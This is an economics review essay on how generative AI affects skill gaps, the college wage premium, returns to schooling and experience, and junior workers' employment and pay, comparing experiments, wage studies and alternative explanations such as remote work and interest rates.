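That reading is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them in the control group. If scores vary as much among them as among other lawyers, the standard error of the juniors' effect is

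√(1/7 + 1/17) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

The data cannot rule out that juniors gained as much as seniors, or that they lost as much. The same rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.52 for the difference between the two groups, which is larger than the difference itself. The trial's registered plan, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, set a maximum sample of 350. The finding that the AI group as a whole did better when working without AI has stronger support, and it is evidence against the fear that three months of assistance erodes skill.

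Dropouts are less of a worry, since about a third of each group failed to finish. The choice of test may matter more, because the faulty draft was AI-generated and lawyers who had spent three months correcting an AI assistant had practised something close to the test. Google also ran and paid for the study, and the firms do patent work for Google.

### What people keep when they stop using AI

Other evidence on unaided performance is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that agents in the call centre who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. These agents, many of them novices, seem to have learned from its suggestions.

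Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. A week later, without AI, students who had been allowed it scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test and wrote better essays. Most AI users had mainly asked it for explanations, and they kept an advantage. The 9 per cent who had it do the writing handed in better essays on the first day but had no advantage in the essays they wrote a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so those who had it do the writing may have had no lasting advantage because they were less interested in the topic.

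Contractor and Reyes cite two more studies that differ in the same way. Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on an unaided test.

The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a trial in which law students who used AI to make sense of legal materials later applied the rules better without it. But stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise. A University of Minnesota Law School article, *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the effects of relying on AI for years are unknown.

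### Agents that do the whole task

In all of these experiments a person remained responsible for the work and AI advised or drafted, but AI agents can now produce the finished document. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares more than a hundred patent drafts, based on ten scientific reports, with the work of a skilled human drafter. Most of the AI set-ups scored higher than the human, and an agent built specially for patents scored highest. An AI model did the scoring, and it may favour text like its own. But in Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, lawyers who have worked at Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer the AI's drafts.

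Neither source tests people of different skill working with an agent, and such trials are still scarce. The patent experiment suggests that agents could widen the gap between juniors and seniors in the same occupation, where assistants narrowed it. If an agent drafts better than both juniors and seniors, differences in drafting skill stop affecting the result. The lawyer then contributes by instructing the agent and catching its mistakes, and the unaided test measured how well people catch mistakes. The wider gap would last only as long as people were better than AI at checking the work.

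### From gaps in output to gaps in pay

Even where AI clearly narrows the gap in output, pay may not follow. Suppose that two support agents earn $3 for each enquiry they resolve. The stronger one resolves 10 an hour and the weaker one 6. AI raises these to 10.5 and 8, so the output gap falls from 51 log points to 27. Several things can then happen to their pay for a 40-hour week:

| Situation | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Pay gap, log points |
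|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,200 | $720 | 51 |
| Same price for each enquiry, and enough enquiries for both | $1,260 | $960 | 27 |
| Employer keeps hourly pay as it was | $1,200 | $720 | 51 |
| Customers send no more enquiries than before | $1,260 | $660 | 65 |
| New workers push the price down to $2 | $840 | $640 | 27 |
| As above, and the stronger worker takes another job at $28 an hour | $1,120 | $640 | 56 |

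Only the second row matches the usual reading of the experiments. In the third row, the employer keeps the whole gain. This is likely at first, because most support agents earn an hourly wage and a firm has no reason to raise it until other employers bid for the same people. The best agents have a particular reason to object, since the tool spreads methods it learned partly from them and they receive nothing for it.

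In the fourth row, the two workers can now resolve 18.5 enquiries an hour, but customers still send only 16. The firm pays for a desk and a software licence for each hour worked, so it keeps the faster worker fully busy and cuts the weaker worker to 27.5 hours. The weaker worker's hourly pay has risen by a third, but their weekly pay has fallen. As with the lawyers' pay, the outcome depends on demand. A software firm may well want 26 per cent more code, but a company whose customers call only when something breaks won't need many more calls answered.

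In the last two rows, people who could not do the job before can do it with AI. Suppose they resolve 7.5 enquiries an hour and will work for $15 an hour, which brings the price per enquiry down to $2. Both original workers now earn less, even though they produce more. The stronger one has better alternatives and leaves. A survey of support agents would then show a narrow spread of pay, while the pay gap between the two original workers would be wider than before AI.

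Changes in staff turnover can also make pay look more unequal. The call-centre tool reduced turnover, according to the review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). If the agents who would otherwise have quit were mostly low-paid, keeping them would widen the measured spread of pay without changing what anyone earns.

Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, also objects that the experiments give juniors and seniors the same task, whereas in real firms juniors do more of the routine, text-based work that AI can take over entirely. Lichtinger reports, from joint work with Hosseini, that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. This does not prove that AI caused the fall, because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. But it does show how juniors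 could gain most from AI in every experiment and still lose ground in the labour market.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a Danish study of eleven occupations in 2024, in which people who used AI chatbots reported saving about 2.8 per cent of their working hours. An average gain that small in ordinary work would hardly change pay, whichever workers received it.

### Why the experiments disagree

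The designs differ in ways that line up fairly well with the results:

| Experiment | Who set the problem | What AI did | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Researchers | Drafted short texts | Weaker writers |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Researchers | Drafted and analysed | Below-average consultants |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customers | Suggested replies | Novices |
| Cui and colleagues | Employers | Suggested code | Newer developers |
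| Otis and colleagues | The workers themselves | Gave advice | Stronger owners |
| Patent trial, drafting | Researchers | Helped to draft | Juniors |
| Patent trial, correcting | Researchers | Nothing, after three months of help | Seniors |

AI helps weaker workers more when somebody else has defined the problem and the AI's answer is usually good enough to use, and stronger workers more when the job requires choosing the problem or judging the answer. Someone can produce better work this month by relying on AI and still be no better at the job in three months, as may have happened to the junior lawyers. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether people who begin their careers with AI ever develop a senior worker's judgement.

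"Weaker" also means different things in different studies. Workers are grouped by experience in the patent trial and the Microsoft data, but by performance in Noy and Zhang and in Dell'Acqua and colleagues. A tool that replaces experience would make pay rise less steeply with age, while one that replaces ability would lower the return to test scores. An experiment that reports a larger gain for "less skilled" workers may therefore be evidence about only one of these effects.

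A trial would need to be much larger than the patent study to settle the question. Detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations between the effects on juniors and seniors four times out of five would take about 620 people, 155 in each of four groups. In the patent study, 91 people took the unaided test. Adding an arm that uses agents instead of assistants would bring the total to 930. The researchers should test everyone without AI at the start and again each year, using work that differs from what the tool does. They would need to assign AI to whole offices rather than individuals, because firms decide on hiring, prices and promotion for the whole office. They would also need to track the pay of people who leave.

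Keeping a control group for that long would be the hard part. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial earlier than planned because developers without the tool were asking for it. Firms might accept a lottery to decide which offices get a new AI agent a year before the others, and a year would be long enough to see the first effects on hiring and pay.

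## What has happened to wages since 2022

Most trials of AI inside firms have lasted only months, but wage statistics now cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The American college wage premium has fallen over those years, after barely moving for many years before. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a working paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, puts the log premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. This means graduates earned 87 per cent more an hour than other workers in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026. The fall of 5.1 log points is almost as large as the rise in EPI's series during the 1990s.

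### How much of the fall AI could explain

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín also compared pay growth across occupations with different AI exposure scores. By 2026, full exposure was associated with 8.6 log points less pay than no exposure. They calculate that this accounts for roughly 28 per cent of the fall in the premium, or 1.4 log points. This implies that the average graduate's exposure score exceeds the average non-graduate's by 1.4/8.6, or about 0.16. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026) gives averages of 0.473 and 0.302, a similar difference of 0.17.

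The calculation assumes that AI slowed pay growth in exposed occupations, though Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call the patterns noncausal. Cleaning and construction work have exposure scores near zero. If employers short of staff after the pandemic bid up pay in those jobs, exposed occupations would have fallen behind even if AI had no effect on them. According to The College Investor, real hourly pay rose by about 3.3 per cent among workers without degrees, which accounts for about three-fifths of the narrowing of the gap with graduates. Rising pay for cleaners does not explain the rest, which came from a fall of about 2 per cent in graduates' real pay, the first in a series that starts in 1979.

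Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín also conclude that employers' relative demand for graduates shrank, the first sustained decline in their series, which begins in 1914. The premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year. In the canonical model with an elasticity of substitution of 1.4, this means the relative supply of graduates outgrew demand by 1.3 × 1.4, or about 1.8 log points a year. Their conclusion therefore holds only if relative supply grew by less than 1.8 log points a year. If supply grew faster, demand was still rising, but too slowly to hold up the premium.

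The labour-force shares that McKay gives for 2000 and 2025 imply that the relative number of graduates grew by 2.4 log points a year on average. The table shows how demand must have changed at that pace and at a slower one:

| Elasticity of substitution | Yearly demand growth if supply grew by 1.0 | Yearly demand growth if supply grew by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 2.5 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
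| 6 | −6.7 | −5.3 |

If supply kept growing at its long-run pace, demand fell only if the elasticity is above about 1.9. Most recent estimates are higher, so demand probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. An elasticity of 6 implies that demand went from growing by about 3 log points a year, as Bengali and colleagues' estimates for 1997 to 2023 suggest, to shrinking by more than 5. Such an abrupt reversal would be remarkable, and part of the apparent fall may be a temporary effect of the tight market for low-paid workers.

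### Codified and tacit knowledge

The premium lumps together everyone with a degree. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, asked how much more people earn for extra schooling and extra experience within the same occupation. Their theory divides a worker's knowledge into two kinds. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, and schooling mostly supplies it. Tacit knowledge is judgement gained through practice, such as a negotiator's sense of when the other side is about to give way.

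AI supplies codified knowledge. If E is the worker's own codified knowledge, M the amount that AI adds and T the worker's tacit knowledge,

ln(wage) = a + ln F(E + M, T)

where a covers whatever affects everyone in the occupation equally, and F is the same kind of production function as in the canonical model. Because E and M are added together, AI is a perfect substitute for what people learned at school. The return to a year of schooling is then

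return to schooling = λ · θ · h

Here λ is the proportion by which a year of school raises a worker's codified knowledge, θ is codified knowledge's share of output, and h is the worker's share of total codified knowledge, E/(E + M).

Suppose a worker learned ten useful things at school, and another year would add one more. Without AI, that year raises the codified knowledge available to the worker by 10 per cent. If AI already supplies ten other things, the same year raises it by only 5 per cent, so it adds less to pay. The worker may still earn more than before, because total output has risen, but the pay gap between workers with more and less schooling shrinks.

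For experience, the equation is

return to experience = (1 − θ) · g − loss from obsolescence

The term g is the proportion by which another year of work increases tacit knowledge, which is large for a beginner and small for a veteran. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that codified and tacit knowledge are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Under this assumption, plentiful codified knowledge lowers θ and makes practical judgement worth more. But some of what people learn at work is specific to one method, and it loses value when AI changes that method.

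A made-up example shows how the two forces combine. Suppose that θ starts at 0.6, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI adds codified knowledge equal to 6 per cent of the worker's own. A year of school raises codified knowledge by 12.5 per cent. A year of work raises tacit knowledge by 20 per cent for someone with three years' experience and by 2 per cent for someone with 25. Obsolescence lowers the return to each year of experience by 0.10 log points.

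| Return to one more year, log points | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 7.50 | 6.91 |
| Experience, after 3 years at work | 8.00 | 8.18 |
| Experience, after 25 years at work | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the model, the return to schooling falls whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of knowledge. The return to early experience rises only if they are complements, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume but do not test.

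### Schooling and experience in exposed occupations

To test the predictions, they used 655,919 observations from the monthly American earnings surveys from January 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Felten, Raj and Seamans's AI exposure scores, which predate ChatGPT, and compared the most exposed quarter with the least exposed. The most exposed quarter includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, and the least exposed includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

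The wage equation is Mincer's, with schooling and experience allowed to have different returns in each group and each period. The estimate for schooling is a difference between differences:

effect = (change in the return in exposed occupations) − (change in the return in unexposed occupations)

In exposed occupations, a year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay before the release of ChatGPT and 6.9 afterwards. In unexposed occupations, the figure was 1.7 log points in both periods. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate the effect at −0.55 log points (standard error 0.19), a fall of about 7 per cent in the return. Over four years of college, this reduces the pay advantage of a degree within exposed occupations by about 2.2 log points.

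The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with 3 years of experience, did not change significantly for those with 15 years, and fell by 0.12 log points for those with 25 years. In the main specification, the change switches from positive to negative at about 18 years.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a rotation in favour of less experienced workers, but the workers who gained most relative to others in the same occupations were in mid-career. A higher return to early experience means that pay rises faster early in a career, so newcomers earn less relative to people who have been working for some time. Adding up the yearly changes, someone with 18 years' experience gained about 2.8 log points on a new entrant. The gain shrinks beyond that point and reaches zero at about 36 years.

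#### Whether the result survives checks

The largest problem is a cap on earnings in the survey. Until March 2023 the Census Bureau recorded any weekly earnings above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount. In April 2023 it began replacing the cap with the average pay of the top 3 per cent of earners, recalculated every month. High earners' recorded pay therefore jumped a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The caps affect 11.5 per cent of observations in exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in unexposed ones.

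Levy Yeyati and colleagues treated each capped figure as a minimum, meaning that the person earned at least that much, and estimated the rest by assuming that log pay follows a normal distribution around its predicted value. They then varied this method and several other choices:

| Version | Effect on the return to a year of schooling, log points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| The old cap applied in every month | −0.53 |
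| A lower cap of $2,000 a week in every month | −0.45 |
| Census Bureau's new averages taken at face value | −0.09 |
| Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores | −0.42 |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | −0.49 |
| A pretended release in January 2020, using data to 2021 | −0.02 |

The pretended release serves as a placebo test. If any economic disruption tended to cause this kind of shift in office jobs, the pandemic should have caused one, and it did not. There was also no trend before the real release, since the four yearly estimates for schooling lie between −0.12 and 0.10.

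The face-value version nearly eliminates the effect, but it gives every top earner in a month the same pay, so it cannot show how pay varies with schooling among them. The result holds when one cap is applied throughout, which is a fairer test. However, both the main estimate and this check assume a shape for the distribution of the highest salaries, which many of the most educated workers earn. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a working paper by Absawy (2026) that used the same survey with AI exposure scores and found a rising education premium. They suspect that the change in the cap can inflate such estimates. Pay records without a cap would resolve the conflict.

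In another check, they compared the bottom quarter of occupations with the next quarter up, neither of which counts as exposed, and found a fall in the return to schooling about as large as the main one. They do not treat this as a challenge to the main result, because the gap between these two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT and the return to experience showed no matching change. But it does show that the return to schooling can shift between groups of occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

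The timing is also odd for an effect that depends on AI use, which should have grown as use spread. The return to schooling in exposed occupations fell by 0.91 log points in the first year, when few firms had reorganised work around chatbots, but the average fall over the whole period is smaller.

The findings on experience are uneven. The early-career rise is much weaker with Eloundou and colleagues' scores. There are signs that the late-career fall began before 2022, and more flexible versions of the equation put the switch from rise to fall at different points in a career. If firms also became more selective about which young people they hired, those they did hire would be abler than before, and their pay would rise faster for that reason.

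### Pay for new jobs and junior staff

If newcomers are losing ground, the loss should be clearest in the pay firms offer for new jobs, because firms rarely cut the pay of people they already employ. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares three kinds of pay between occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure in information, finance, professional services and similar industries.

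| Measure of pay | Latest year | Gap that opened after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of everyone in the occupation | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |

The order fits the idea that offers change first. The first two rows are more reliable because the starting-pay figures come partly from a data company's estimates, which draw on advertisements and salary websites.

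Pay in highly exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones by about 7.5 per cent for junior positions and 3.2 per cent for mid-level positions, with no significant change for senior ones. Relative pay fell for junior staff over 40 as well as for those in their twenties, so age alone does not explain the pattern. These results agree with Levy Yeyati and colleagues' finding that pay rose more steeply over the first part of a career.

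Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in total employment, but workers in occupations exposed to AI changed jobs less often. The yearly rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and workers' decisions to leave depended less on pay. Azar and colleagues interpret this as employers gaining power to set wages, since people with fewer offers elsewhere have to accept the pay they get. That could lower pay in exposed jobs even if AI did little of the work, provided workers and firms expected it to do more.

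#### Young workers and new graduates

Payroll records show a different kind of adjustment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which processes pay for American firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by exposure.

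Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, so these figures don't indicate mass unemployment. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them.

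The pattern was strongest where people used Claude mainly to hand over tasks, while young people's employment held up where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, as Levy Yeyati's team does, that AI replaces the codified knowledge that new graduates bring and complements the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. But they did not find that employers had adjusted base pay, which conflicts with Azar and colleagues' results. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms and measures the pay of people in work, while advertisements measure offers. Even so, the 4.9 per cent gap in ordinary median pay is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding.

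*Canaries in the Coal Mine* finds that employment of the youngest workers fell by 17.9 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The estimated fall is 17.8 per cent after controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates and 15.2 per cent after controlling for remote work. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9.1 per cent, which is only marginally significant. With all three controls it is 8.0 per cent, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

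The biggest weakness in the evidence is that the estimated effect shrinks after allowing for education, and the meaning of this is disputed. If demand for all graduates weakened for some other reason, allowing for education correctly removes a false effect. If AI hurts young people because they bring book learning to graduate jobs, it removes part of the real effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also on somewhat different paths around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The Stanford team therefore calls its results descriptive facts, and its paper's title refers to early warnings.

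A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors had initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13 per cent in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Students choose a major years before they look for work, so this comparison is less open to the objection that people leave exposed occupations and change who remains there. But computer science is probably among the most exposed majors, and technology firms cut hiring after 2022 for reasons other than AI, so the declines may partly reflect that slump. Phil Hill, who writes about technology in education, reads the new research on majors as stronger evidence for a role for AI, with the technology slump still part of the explanation (*A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, 2026).

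### Evidence from Beijing and Denmark

Studies outside the United States help because interest rates, labour laws and pandemic policies differ there. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, used about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They scored each neighbourhood by how exposed its 2018 jobs were to AI. After 2022, advertised pay in a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed was about 13 per cent lower than would otherwise be expected. The effect of exposure on pay was less favourable where education was higher, which is the opposite of skill bias.

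The evidence that AI was the cause is weak, however. The yearly effect was largest in 2023, at about 17.5 per cent, and was smaller and no longer statistically significant in 2024. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese chatbots reached the general public only during 2023, so the biggest loss came before most people could have used the technology much. Pay in highly exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening its control of technology firms. The estimate hardly changed when He and colleagues controlled for that crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump, but they could test for earlier trends in only two years. A second method, which predicted exposure from national job growth, failed the test for earlier trends.

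The most careful evidence that AI has not affected pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly earnings records. They chose 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and compared people who had taken up AI chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

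By December 2024 the effects of AI chatbots on earnings and recorded hours in Denmark were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects above 2 per cent. The result is the same for daily users and for workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Denmark is a good place to look for such effects because hiring and firing cost little there and most workers in the occupations studied negotiate their pay every year. However, about 8 per cent of users had new tasks even where the employer did nothing to promote AI, and 85 per cent of users put the time they saved into other work.

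Part of the disagreement arises because the null result from Denmark applies to using AI, while the wage losses in the United States apply to working in an occupation that AI can enter. Suppose that AI lowers the price of translation by 5 per cent. Translators would earn less whether or not they used chatbots, so a comparison between users and non-users would show no effect. A comparison between translators and bricklayers would show the 5 per cent fall, but it would also include the effects of anything else that had happened to office work since 2022.

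The Danish evidence on young workers fits the AI explanation less well. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that had encouraged chatbots did not cut young staff more than others did. If AI caused the fall, firms that use it should have cut more. Firms could be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues list among the problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. Still, the simplest reading is that something other than chatbot use accounted for most of the Danish fall up to the end of 2024. The records end before AI agents were in wide use.

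One Danish finding supports Autor's forecast that AI would let more people do expert work. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office roles that require no formal credential. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, though people usually change occupation because the new job pays better. Too few workers moved to affect average earnings.

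### Other explanations for the fall

Several things happened to the American labour market at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and economists disagree about how much of the change each explains. Introducing the abstract on the college premium on the blog Marginal Revolution, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I do not see AI as driving these changes". He gave no reasons, but several are possible.

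Low-wage employers competed hard for staff after the pandemic, which pushed up pay at the bottom. On the figures above, this could account for most of the narrowing. Katz describes a modest narrowing of American wage inequality over the decade to 2025, so part of it began before generative AI. Competition for staff explains the pay of workers without degrees well, but it does little to explain why graduates' real pay fell or why juniors lost ground to seniors within the same firms.

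**Technology hiring and interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology firms then shed staff they had hired during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, which fits the rise in interest rates better than the arrival of chatbots. But the return to schooling fell by almost as much when Levy Yeyati and colleagues left out computer and mathematical jobs. The shortfall among young workers also remained when the Stanford team of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen left out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the team accepts that interest rates affect overall employment but finds them a poor explanation for a loss so concentrated among beginners.

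Firms whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people, who need less supervision. The New York Fed (2026) estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. In jobs that can be done remotely, young graduates' unemployment rate rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while the rate for workers aged 29 and over fell slightly, WTOP (2026) reports. In jobs that must be done in person, such as nursing, the gap between young and old hardly changed. Researchers at the London School of Economics reached a similar view from hiring in four countries, according to NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026).

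Remote work is the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for young graduates' difficulties up to 2024, because it explains why age matters. The two effects are hard to separate, since language models can help with most jobs that people can do from home. When researchers have controlled for both, the estimated effect of AI exposure has shrunk only a little. Azar and colleagues still found lower pay in exposed occupations after controlling for remote work. It is also not obvious why remote work would lower the return to schooling among people who already have jobs.

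If the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is 1.4, long-run growth in the number of graduates can explain the whole fall in the graduate wage premium without any decline in demand. The slower flow of inventions that Hassan and colleagues describe would also lower the premium, but over many decades, which is too gradual to explain a fall of 5 log points in four years.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether young graduates are doing unusually badly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that their outcomes are mostly no worse than those of young people without degrees. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the market and AI use was more widespread than before. It finds no jump in their unemployment compared with earlier summers, older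 graduates or young people without degrees, even when counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. It does find some link with remote work. ThePrint reports that, according to Cleveland Fed researchers, the rate at which unemployed young graduates find jobs has declined steadily since around 2000, long before any of the recent causes.

Unemployment can stay level while young people settle for worse jobs, as the Census Bureau's finding about lower-paying sectors suggests. These results are therefore consistent with the evidence on starting pay, but they make it unlikely that AI has already kept large numbers of graduates out of work. The best estimate is that AI accounts for between none and about a third of the fall in the premium, and for a larger share of the losses among junior office staff.

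### What would decide

The quickest improvement would be to use uncapped earnings records from tax or social-security data, matched to workers' schooling and occupation. These would show whether the return to schooling fell among high earners or whether that result comes from how Levy Yeyati and colleagues filled in missing salaries.

The explanations also imply different outcomes over the next few years. If low-wage pay growth caused the fall in the premium, the fall should stop or reverse when the labour market for low-paid workers loosens. If AI caused it, graduates' pay should keep slipping as AI improves, most of all in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. If remote work is hurting young people, they should recover at firms that bring staff back to the office, and young workers in jobs exposed to AI but tied to a place, such as bank tellers, should not be doing badly now.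 Monthly payroll data broken down by age and AI exposure, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) publishes, will give the earliest sign, although these ADP figures need checking against national surveys.

Denmark's records could show whether the firms that adopt AI are the ones that stop hiring beginners. Another survey round covering 2025 and 2026 would capture the use of AI agents, which can take over a junior's work in a way that the chatbots of 2024 mostly could not. Researchers should also follow the Americans who were 22 to 25 in 2023 until they reach 30. If they catch up with earlier cohorts, the loss was temporary. If their pay stays low and they have missed the years when people pick up tacit knowledge, employers will eventually run short of experienced staff, and the return to experience should rise sharply.
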